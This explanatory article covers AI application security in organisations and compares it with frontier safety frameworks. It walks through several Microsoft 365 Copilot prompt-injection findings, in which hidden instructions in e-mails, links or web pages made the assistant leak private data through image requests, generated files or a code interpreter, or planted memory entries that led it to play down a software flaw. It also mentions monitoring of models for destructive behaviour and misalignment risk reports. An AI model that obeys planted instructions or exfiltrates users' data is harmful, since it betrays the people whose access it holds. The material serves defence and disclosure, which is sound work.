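# Safety and security of AI applications in organisations

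## What application-level safety and security means, and how it differs from frontier risk

Organisations usually use artificial intelligence as a finished product, such as a chatbot that answers customers, an assistant that searches company files, or a coding tool that edits a live database. Such a product is an AI application, which combines a model with instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and filters. The model is the trained part, which takes in text and produces text. The developer is the company that trains the model and offers it to others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest developers. The deployer is the organisation that uses the application for its staff or customers.

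Application-level risk is the risk of harm from the way an organisation builds, connects and uses a particular application. For example, a confidential file may reach the wrong reader, or a chatbot may promise a discount that does not exist. Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Developers have published rules for frontier risk since 2023. Much of the work on application-level risk falls to deployers, who did not train the model and usually cannot change it.

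### The parts of an application

An imaginary insurer runs an assistant on the inbox where customers write about payments. One customer writes that she cancelled her car policy in March but the company still took £64 in April. The insurer's software assembles one long text for the model. The text starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user writes. These tell it to answer politely, refund only overpayments, and hand complaints to a person. The customer's email comes next, followed by her payment record and the refund rules. The software gets these last two through retrieval, which means fetching documents or messages and adding them to what the model reads before it answers.

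From all this the model produces a reply or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, such as one to refund £64 to the customer. Ordinary software carries out the request if the assistant's permissions allow it and no guardrail stops it. A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the model's own training. For instance, the insurer may use one to hold any request above £200 until a person approves it. The assistant is also an agent, because it takes actions through tools over several steps with limited human direction.

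Each of these parts can fail, mostly in its own way. The model can write that customers have thirty days to cancel when the contract gives them fourteen. The system prompt can contain last year's refund rules, or a password that someone put there for convenience and that a user may be able to get the model to reveal. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise treating system prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover and never storing secrets in them.

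Retrieval can fetch the file of another customer with the same surname, and the model then gives an accurate summary of it to the wrong person. Further training would not have helped, because the fault lies in the search. Similarly, a control that stops a model from reproducing its training data does not fix a document store that is open to too many people. This is why Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want privacy tested across the whole application.

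The refund tool might accept any bank account number when it should accept only the one on file. How much damage this flaw can do depends on the assistant's permissions. If its access key opens the whole payments system, a mistaken refund can send any amount to anyone. Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, which here is refunds to known accounts up to a fixed sum. Guardrails block some honest customers and miss some dishonest ones, and a filter that looks for suspicious words will not catch a wrong account number. Human review can fail too, because a clerk who has approved four hundred correct refunds may approve the next one without reading it.

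### Safety, security and the main failures

Here, safety concerns harm that occurs without an attacker, and security concerns harm that an attacker causes. (Usage varies; Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list safety as an objective of security, alongside confidentiality and privacy.) The same wrong refund can be a failure of either. Suppose the assistant pays the wrong person once in a thousand e-mails. With five hundred e-mails a day and no one trying to cheat, the insurer averages one mistake every two days, finds it when the accounts fail to balance, and recovers most of the money. But a fraudster who works out what triggers the mistake can send that e-mail every time, so the average error rate on ordinary e-mails is a fair measure of safety but a poor measure of security.

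Four kinds of failure come up repeatedly in reports of AI incidents:

- Data leakage is confidential information reaching people or systems that should not have it, with or without an attacker. The file of the customer with the same surname is an example.
- Misuse is deliberate use of an application for a harmful or forbidden purpose. A clerk who asks the assistant for a former partner's new address misuses it, although the software works exactly as designed.
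- Direct prompt injection happens when the person using the application types instructions meant to override those of the deployer.
- Indirect prompt injection comes through content that the application reads: a web page, an attachment, a shared document. Somebody has hidden instructions in it, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

Indirect injection is the strangest of these to people used to ordinary software, because the victim need not do anything wrong. The insurer's clerk might ask for a summary of the morning's post, for example, when one attachment contains hidden instructions for the model. Jailbreaking, a related term, means getting a model to break its safety rules. An attacker may use an injection to do this, but may also use one to get data or money without asking for anything the model was trained to refuse.

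The weakness comes from how a model receives text. A database can take a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so a name that looks like a command is still treated as a name. A language model receives the system prompt, the e-mail and the retrieved documents through a single channel, as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Markers in the sequence show where the deployer's part ends and another begins, and developers train models to give the deployer's part more weight. But this learned tendency is not fully reliable, and no mechanism forces the model to treat an attachment only as information. Developers also can't train the model to ignore all instructions in documents, because much useful work consists of following them. For example, a clerk may ask the assistant to fill in a form according to the notes printed on it.

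Testers usually report the strength of a defence as an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. If 4 attacks out of 200 produce an unauthorised refund, the rate is 2%. The rate depends on which attacks the testers chose and what they counted as success, and it understates the danger from an attacker who can try repeatedly. It also applies only to the application tested. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The insurer could halve its exposure by lowering the refund limit, without changing the model.

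### What frontier safety frameworks track and promise

Work on frontier risk starts instead with the model and what it could do in the worst hands or circumstances. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. These frameworks centre on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes thresholds as levels of capability that would pose severe risk and call for new, robust protections.

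OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deliberately sets a high bar. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm meets five tests: there is a plausible path to it, evaluations can measure the capability behind it, it is severe, it is new compared with what people could do without frontier AI (OpenAI suggests 2021 as the baseline), and it is either immediate or beyond remedy. The insurer's bad refund fails at least three tests, because it is small, fraudsters obtained refunds long before 2021, and the bank can often reverse the payment.

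Three capabilities met the criteria: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal.

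Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) covers similar risks and adds large-scale harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological threats, and misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It has set Tracked Capability Levels below some of them, for harm that is significant but not severe. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

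Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Its thresholds include help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, and the automation of research. Another threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, is unusual because it depends partly on how a system is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and an insurer's security team would recognise such access as a question of permissions.

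Developers' commitments at a threshold vary considerably. OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and it will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. Google accepts a model that has reached a misuse threshold if it judges the risk remaining after safeguards acceptable. In making that judgement, it may consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with few protections.

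Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to commit to those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, but the change leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to. In return, Anthropic has committed to publishing regular Risk Reports, some of them subject to outside review.

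OpenAI's rules faced their hardest test in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, but continued other work on the model. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold and that the new safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Whether the partial pause counts as the halt described in the framework depends on when one considers the new safeguards "specified", which OpenAI judged for itself. The company has also announced that it will revise the framework.

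### The two compared

The table sets the two kinds of risk side by side. It describes typical cases, and some of its lines blur in practice.

| | Application-level risk | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Object of testing | The finished application, with its data, tools and guardrails in place | The most a model can do, and then the safeguards around it |
| Adversary | Fraudsters, outsiders who plant instructions, dishonest insiders; often nobody | Would-be weapon makers, skilled hackers, states, thieves of the model itself; possibly the model |
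| Size of harm | From one wrong refund to a company-wide breach | Thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, by OpenAI's measure |
| Tolerance for failure | A low rate, if staff can notice and undo the damage | As near to none as possible for the severe outcome, though single safeguards may fail |
| Responsibility | Mainly the deployer; developer and suppliers for the parts they control | Mainly the developer |
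| Evidence | Success and error rates, logs, audits, incident records | Capability tests, and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |

This difference in tolerance explains many of the other differences between application-level and frontier risk. A company can learn from small failures because it survives them and they leave records, but learning about engineered pathogens from real incidents would be unacceptable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by an international group of experts under the China-based World Internet Conference, therefore puts prompt containment first where harm is frequent and spreads quickly. Where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse, it says developers need capability tests and thresholds before release.

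Still, frontier safeguards sometimes fail, as application safeguards do. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks aimed at cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI's case for release relies on further layers behind the refusals, including classifiers (automatic filters), account checks and monitoring, much as the insurer relies on a refund limit when the model has been fooled.

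Application-level risk and frontier risk differ more in their evidence. An insurer can count wrong refunds, but a developer has no record of catastrophes to count, so it has to reason from indirect signs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses misalignment through a chain of numbered claims with graded confidence. It rates dangerous hidden abilities as "unlikely", for example, and severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice as "very unlikely". Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Outsiders can examine such an argument but cannot check it against a loss ratio.

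Responsibility is the least clear distinction between application-level and frontier risk. The World Internet Conference proposes dividing it according to how much control each party actually has over models, permissions and applications. At least two companies, and often more, would then share responsibility for the insurer's assistant. The law has also begun to distinguish developers' responsibilities from deployers'.

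### Whether the same practices can serve both

There is a serious argument for keeping application-level safety separate from frontier risk. OpenAI sets a high threshold for severe harm so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and separate research for a similar reason. A team responsible for every wrong refund may have little time left to work on risks from pathogens. Deployers have the opposite worry, because a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still send one customer's file to another if nobody tested the insurer's document store.

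However, the controls for the two kinds of risk look increasingly alike. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that search the activity of the company's models for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour. A bank or an insurer would want to catch the same things in its own agents. The same programme isolates workloads from the internet and reduces standing access rights, in line with the principle of least privilege. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds an overhead equal to roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, and on-call staff must pause the activity if they cannot clear an alarm within thirty minutes. Few deployers could copy this arrangement as it stands, though some could buy it as part of a product.

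Testing may be harder to share. Google gives a model extra tools and computing power to find the limits of what it can do and learn how dangerous it could become. The insurer wants to know how its own assistant behaves in everyday use, with the refund limit switched on. Both might use the same simulated inbox and the same collection of attacks but draw different conclusions from the same result.

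It is still unclear how far application-level and frontier risk can share evaluation, monitoring and governance, and where each needs its own. Incidents and tests since 2023 can help us judge this if we examine which part of the application failed in each case, who could have seen the failure, and whether a practice designed for one kind of risk would have caught or contained the other.

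## Microsoft 365 Copilot: hidden instructions that leaked company data, 2025–2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An employee can ask it what a supplier promised last month, and it searches her e-mail, files and chats for the answer. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published four findings that each showed how an outsider could have obtained private data through a Copilot product. They named the findings EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, a consumer product, and the other three affected the version that organisations buy. Microsoft has repaired all the flaws, and none of the researchers reported a real victim.

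### Three conditions for a leak

All four leaks depended on the same three conditions. The assistant could read private data, it took in content from a stranger, and it had some way to send data out.

A clerk at the insurer might ask Copilot how much parental leave she can take. Copilot would fetch the staff handbook, along with an e-mail that a stranger sent the day before containing instructions for the assistant. If Copilot followed them, it could take confidential information from the material it was working with and include it in a request to the stranger's server. The attack requires private data to steal, the stranger's instructions to steal it, and a way to send it outside the company. Without the last of these, the information would appear only on the screen of the clerk, who was entitled to see it.

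The first two conditions are hard to give up because they make the product useful. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, Teams chat history and Office files for her, as well as the company's documents in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's services for storing and sharing files. Only employees can open Copilot, but outsiders can add text to what it searches by emailing an employee.

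The route by which data leaves is easier to overlook, since nobody at the insurer gave Copilot a tool for sending data to outsiders. A chat window that displays pictures can still send data out, because the browser requests each picture from a server and the address it requests can contain other information. Functions that fetch web pages, save files or run code can also leak data.

Ravia's team calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source leads a large language model (LLM) to use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia regards this as a breach of least privilege. The stranger who sent the e-mail has no right to the company's files, but Copilot has all the clerk's rights, and the e-mail can influence how Copilot uses them. Ordinary access controls do not detect this, because Copilot opens only files that the clerk may open.

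### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security, found EchoLeak in January 2025. Its researchers had set out to learn whether AI agents had a basic weakness like the software flaws that let attackers take over computers in the 1990s. They spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

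Anyone could exploit EchoLeak by sending the victim one e-mail. It is called a "zero-click" flaw because the victim did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything. She only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the message. The attack could then expose anything in the model's context, which is the text the model was processing at that moment. This included the conversation so far, the documents and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as her name and her organisation's. The context did not contain everything she could open, but it would often include whatever she was working on.

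Microsoft had four safeguards against such an attack, and all of them failed in Aim's tests. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a second control removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, and a third limited the sites from which the browser could load images. Copilot also normally cited its sources, which should have pointed the user to the strange e-mail. Ravia adds that, to the team's knowledge, neither administrator settings nor user caution could have prevented the attack.

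Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw. It attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had finished by the time Aim published on June 11. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very slow for such a flaw, partly because the problem was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. Microsoft said it had updated its products and customers did not need to do anything.

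A year later, the data security company Varonis found another way to attack Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026), which it published on June 15, describes a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that an attacker could exploit if an employee clicked one link. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so tools that look for fraudulent websites were unlikely to block it. It also contained the attacker's instructions, which Copilot treated as the employee's own request. Screening retrieved documents for hidden instructions would not have helped, because the instructions were in the link.

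SearchLeak could reach e-mails, meeting details and company files because the search ran with the victim's permissions. Varonis's demonstration took only the title of one e-mail, but such titles often contain one-time login codes, and an attacker could easily go on to take other material covered by the same search. Varonis had used a similar method against Copilot Personal in an earlier finding called Reprompt, and was surprised that it worked on the enterprise product too.

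Assessments of SearchLeak's severity differed. The Next Web reported that Microsoft listed the flaw on June 4 as CVE-2026-42824 (a CVE number identifies a publicly catalogued software flaw) and rated it critical. But Microsoft gave it only 6.5 on the standard ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). A security team that prioritised flaws by Microsoft's score alone would have given SearchLeak medium priority.

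Varonis published its next finding, *CoSnitch* (2026), on August 18. It concerns Copilot Personal, which people can connect to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and OneDrive. One click on a link was again enough to make the assistant search those services and send the results to an outsider, using its ordinary ability to fetch a web page. In one test, Copilot retrieved an e-mail containing a plain-text password. Varonis found part of the flaw by questioning Copilot about its own design, which revealed details that Microsoft had not documented.

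CoSnitch also included a flaw that could affect Copilot's advice after the data had been stolen. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, the page could plant an instruction in Copilot's memory, the store of notes about a user that the assistant carries from one conversation to the next. The instruction stayed until the user deleted it by hand, even if they changed their password or set up the device again. In one of Varonis's examples, a planted instruction led Copilot to play down a known software flaw.

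CoSnitch is a flaw in a consumer product, so Varonis somewhat overstates the case when it describes it as a threat to enterprises. United Nations University lists it as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8, and treats it as a consumer problem separate from those of the enterprise version. It affects employers when staff connect work accounts to their own AI assistants. Microsoft released the fix on August 18, eight months after Varonis reported the flaws.

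By then the team behind EchoLeak was back at work on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the researchers had become Cato AI Labs. On December 3, 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three more zero-click attacks. Each started with an e-mail that the victim did not need to open, and each had a different way out:

- In the first attack, Copilot's answer contained an image, and Microsoft's search service Bing passed the data on when the browser loaded it.
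- The second used Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files that Copilot had created. Microsoft's servers processed these in the background and sent data out as they did so.
- The third went through the code interpreter, a function that lets Copilot run small programs in a closed environment, or sandbox.

The second attack could succeed after the employee had stopped using Copilot. In *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reports that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. The third attack broke the guarantee in Microsoft's documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. The flaw's severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, though nobody has confirmed that they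 had the same flaw.

Cato's researchers found these weaknesses using AI agents, which wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt under human direction. If criminals can do the same, defences that rely on attackers giving up will become weaker.

### What the repairs removed

The table compares the four disclosures by how the stranger's instructions arrived and how data left.

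| | What the victim did | Way in | Way out | Microsoft's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | E-mail | Links and images in answers | First attempt in April 2025, complete by June 11 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | The link itself | Image request through Bing | By June 15, 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Clicked a link, or asked for a summary of a web page | The link or the page | Web-page fetching | August 18, 2026 |
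| ReLeak | Asked Copilot a question | E-mail | Images through Bing, generated files, code interpreter | Code interpreter on September 17, files on November 11, images on November 15, 2026 |

Microsoft's statement on EchoLeak does not explain the repair, and Varonis does not describe the repairs to SearchLeak and CoSnitch. ReLeak shows that in the summer of 2026 a stranger's e-mail could still reach the model alongside private data, and that the model could still follow the e-mail's instructions. The EchoLeak repair therefore left the first two conditions in place. It probably blocked particular routes by which data could leave, and may also have improved the filtering of incoming content.

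It is harder to tell which part of SearchLeak Microsoft fixed. Microsoft had repaired the flaw by mid-June, yet the attacks that Cato reported between July 29 and August 20 included one that used a similar route through Bing. Either Microsoft had stopped the link from acting as an instruction and left Bing alone, or it had closed only one form of the Bing route. The fix for CoSnitch is even less clear, since Microsoft could have blocked automatic instructions in links, which gave a stranger a way in, or limited fetching, which let the data out. The memory flaw probably needed a separate fix.

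The clearest evidence comes from ReLeak, where Microsoft fixed three routes for leaking data on three different dates, which suggests that it closed them separately. There is no sign in any of the four cases that Microsoft removed Copilot's access to private data.

This pattern makes commercial sense. An assistant without access to company files can answer only general questions, and one that ignores mail from outsiders would be useless for the insurer's customer inbox. Closing a route by which data can leave removes much less that users value, because few people will miss a particular kind of image link. But Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, points out that as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each addition also gave data a new route out.

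Gruss told Goldman in 2025 that a lasting solution would need a different design, in which the models or the applications around them separate trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. Researchers have since tested such designs and measured the results, which belong in the discussion of agent hijacking.

### Whether too little has changed

Faisal quotes Cato's researchers as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had fixed the flaw and was adding "defense-in-depth measures", meaning several barriers one behind another, like the layers OpenAI relies on for Astra. With such measures, a filter may miss some malicious e-mails without the whole defence failing. Cato got past the filter, but that alone does not show that the whole defence failed. A better test is whether data left the company.

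According to Faisal, Microsoft's protection against injected instructions stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks, and the later barriers did not stop them either. The sandbox's failure is the most troubling. A filter that judges whether an e-mail contains hidden instructions has to interpret language and will sometimes be wrong, but cutting a program off from the network is an old technique that does not depend on the model's judgement. Deployers rely on such controls to protect them when the model has been fooled.

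In Microsoft's favour, its barriers made attacks difficult. EchoLeak took specialists months, and SearchLeak needed three separate weaknesses, each of which Varonis considers necessary. Microsoft also repaired some flaws faster than before. It closed the code interpreter route four to seven weeks after Cato reported it, and the other two routes for extracting data after twelve to sixteen weeks, compared with five months for EchoLeak. CoSnitch took longer, at eight months, although it concerned a different product.

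The number of disclosures is a poor measure of whether Copilot has become more or less secure, because more researchers now examine it, they have better tools, and the product does more than it did in 2025. There are also more disclosures than these four. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, written up from a conference talk, covers further flaws in the business and consumer versions. Its author reported them in 2025, and Microsoft has since patched them. Measuring whether Copilot has become harder to hijack would require running the same attacks against successive versions and comparing the success rates.

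Cato also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection for AI applications, and Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by recommending the company's own guardrail. Microsoft's repairs are good evidence that the flaws were real, but the verdict on progress is the researchers' opinion. It is convincing on the narrower point that, more than a year after EchoLeak, Copilot could still follow instructions hidden in an unread e-mail, and Microsoft was still blocking routes for leaking data after outsiders had found them.

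### Real attacks and demonstrations

The evidence that criminals never used these flaws varies in strength. For EchoLeak, Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and as the operator of the service it was best placed to check. For SearchLeak, WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reported no public evidence of active exploitation at the time of disclosure. The statements on CoSnitch and ReLeak come from the companies that found them. Varonis has seen no evidence of attacks, and Cato knows of no affected customers, but neither company can check every account that might have been targeted.

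Victims might also have missed the attacks. Varonis explains that CoSnitch's outgoing requests looked like Copilot's routine web-page visits, and that a change to Copilot's memory left no log entry that security tools would flag. EchoLeak could keep the malicious e-mail out of Copilot's list of sources. A lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that no attacks took place. A better reason to think they were rare is that they were difficult, and a thief could often get the same data more easily with a stolen password or access key.

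The researchers showed that damage was possible by sending instructions to test accounts and receiving data at servers they controlled. Establishing harm in a real case would require evidence that somebody planted an instruction, the assistant retrieved and followed it, data reached the attacker, and the loss harmed someone. Planted instructions are the easiest of these to count, because they stay in mailboxes and on web pages where a scanner can find them. Counting them would overstate the harm, since filters stop some and assistants never retrieve others, while counting only confirmed victims would probably understate it.

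To find out whether an attempt succeeded, the insurer needs records of which outside messages the assistant retrieved before an answer and which outgoing requests followed. With only a list of suspicious e-mails, it can show that somebody made an attempt, but not whether it succeeded. Even complete records of the four Copilot flaws would not show how often criminals attempt prompt injection against other products.

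### What a deployer can change

Copilot's customers could not fix these flaws themselves. Faisal notes that Microsoft fixed ReLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This is convenient and protects even careless customers, but it also makes them dependent on the vendor. From late July to mid-November 2026, Microsoft and Cato knew of weaknesses that the organisations using Copilot did not know about. It is normal practice to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, so that attackers do not learn how to exploit it. A deployer should therefore assume that its assistant has undisclosed flaws, and limit in advance the damage they could do.

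The most useful limit is on what the assistant can read. Copilot has the same permissions as the person using it, so overly generous permissions let an attacker reach more data. Suppose someone at the insurer shared the salary folder with the whole company in 2019 and never withdrew the link. An attack on any clerk could now reach the salaries. If the insurer withdraws the link, the attacker has to target someone in the personnel department.

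In a survey by CoreView, which sells management software for Microsoft 365, 63% of organisations said they defer or limit reviews of who has access to what, SecurityBrief reported. Among respondents whose organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot, 73% said one reason was fear that AI would reveal confidential information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*. CoreView benefits from such worries, but the two figures are consistent, since an organisation that has not checked its permissions has good reason to fear what an assistant might find.

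Companies also label messages as confidential, partly to keep automated systems away from them, but in early 2026 a fault led Copilot to summarise labelled e-mails in users' drafts and sent items. Microsoft told Fox News that it had corrected the fault worldwide and that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is reassuring about access by colleagues, but less so about prompt injection, where the attacker uses the victim's own authorised access. A deployer can check that its labels work by putting a harmless labelled message in a test mailbox and asking Copilot about it, then repeating the test after major updates.

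Varonis recommends treating Copilot like a privileged insider, reviewing its access and watching for unusual behaviour as a company would with an employee who has broad access. It also advises removing unneeded connections to other services and checking whether existing monitoring would detect Copilot suddenly reading hundreds of files. Employers can forbid staff to connect work accounts to consumer assistants. After a suspected attack, they can have staff check the assistant's memory as well as change their passwords.

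An organisation that builds its own application has more control over how data can leave it. The insurer's refund assistant does not need to display pictures from the internet or fetch web pages, so the insurer can leave both functions out. Where a function is necessary, Varonis advises making the model's output safe before the browser displays it, and checking whether any approved website will pass requests on to others. Buyers of a finished product can at least ask the vendor which functions can send data out, and whether an administrator can turn them off.

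## Samsung, Salesloft Drift and McKinsey's Lilli: data leaks without an attack on the model

The attacks on Copilot worked because a model followed a stranger's instructions. Company data has also leaked through AI applications without anyone tricking a model. In 2023, staff at Samsung pasted confidential material into ChatGPT. In August 2025, thieves took access tokens from Drift, a chat product for company websites, and used them to copy customer records from other companies. In early 2026, a security start-up used ordinary web flaws to get into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey.

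### Samsung and the text that staff paste

Fortune (2023) reported that one Samsung employee gave ChatGPT confidential source code and asked for help with a faulty database. Another pasted in the record of an entire meeting to get minutes. Dark Reading counts three such incidents and, citing The Economist, says Samsung first responded by limiting prompts to 1,024 bytes and considering discipline for staff who shared company data. That limit, about 170 words of English, would exclude most programs but still allow an employee to paste in a trade secret.

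At the end of April 2023, Samsung went further and banned generative AI tools in the division that makes its phones and home appliances, according to *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023). In a memo summarised by Verdict, Samsung warned that outside servers would keep text entered into the tools, that it would be hard to recover or delete, and that other users might see it. Samsung later called the ban temporary.

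The employees were presumably entitled to see this material, and ChatGPT did what they asked. Samsung lost control of the text as soon as the employees sent it, whether or not anyone at OpenAI read it. There is no public evidence that the text reached a competitor.

How a provider handles pasted text depends largely on the account. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI said that year that it trained its models on what users submitted, and warned them not to upload anything confidential. A model trained on a document can sometimes reproduce parts of it, especially passages that occur many times in the training data, so a single meeting record is unlikely to resurface this way. The copy on the provider's servers is the more practical concern, because an employee, a thief or a court can gain access to it.

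By 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could train on conversations from consumer accounts unless the user turned this off, while their business contracts excluded training by default. OpenAI generally removed a consumer chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, and larger business customers could set their own retention periods. Providers' staff could read some conversations, for instance to investigate abuse. Google also had people review samples of conversations from its consumer Gemini app, and kept those samples for up to three years even if the user deleted the chat.

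A court can override such terms. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts and ChatGPT Team, a plan sold to small businesses. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts required OpenAI to keep none of their data. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. An employer therefore needs to check the terms of its particular plan, because the order did not exempt every business plan.

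### How common unapproved use is, and whether bans work

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines shadow AI as the use of AI without the employer's approval or oversight. Some of the best recent evidence on it comes from Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the main results. About 45% of employees now regularly use AI on work devices, with or without permission, and 67% of users access AI services on these devices through non-company accounts. The material they submit most often is source code, as in one of the Samsung incidents.

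Verizon also ranks shadow AI third among the harmful things insiders do without meaning harm. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) traces this ranking to records from data-loss-prevention software, which checks for confidential material leaving a company's devices. These records can capture rule-breaking that staff might not admit to in a survey. But they cover only companies that run the software, and they miss whatever employees type into their own phones.

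Security Boulevard applies the 67% to all employees, but Verizon's wording refers to AI users. If both percentages describe the same workforce, about three in ten employees regularly use AI through a private account.

IBM's figures cover a different group, 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied them for IBM's 2026 report (IBM, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, 2026). Callahan's *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* reports that the share of breaches involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. Since every organisation in the sample had a breach, the figure cannot show how common shadow AI is among employers in general, or how often it leads to a breach.

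Other companies had also restricted chatbots. Amazon had warned its staff in January 2023 against uploading confidential information, and JPMorgan and Bank of America had reportedly banned ChatGPT. Three years later, source code still tops Verizon's list, but Verizon's totals combine companies that ban chatbots with companies that don't, so they don't show whether bans work. Kiteworks, a vendor of data-security software, argues from the same data that supervised access is better than a ban, because employees do this for convenience, just as they once e-mailed work to their private accounts. The argument is plausible, but it infers which policy works better from employees' motives, and Kiteworks sells tools for supervised access.

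A ban can stop some leaks. If an insurer blocks chatbot websites on its laptops, a clerk can no longer carelessly paste a customer's medical report into one. But if she has forty letters to summarise by five o'clock, she may send them to her own phone and use a chatbot there. The insurer then has no record of the leak, and its monitoring wrongly suggests that fewer leaks are happening. A ban is more likely to last if the employer also provides an approved tool that does the job about as well. To find out whether its ban works, the insurer would have to survey staff anonymously about chatbot use on their own devices, as well as count blocked uploads.

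### How one stolen set of tokens opened hundreds of companies

Drift is an AI chat agent that greets visitors on a company's website and passes their enquiries to the company's staff. Salesloft, which owns Drift, let customers connect it to Salesforce, the online database where many businesses keep their contacts, sales and support requests.

When an administrator connects Drift to Salesforce, she logs in to Salesforce and approves the request. Salesforce then gives Drift a token, a long string of characters that Drift presents on later visits instead of a password. Most services issue these tokens through a standard called OAuth. Drift never learns the administrator's password, and she can cancel the token without changing her password. But Salesforce normally accepts the token from anyone who presents it. A thief who has it needs neither her password nor a code from her phone, because she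 passed those checks when she approved the connection.

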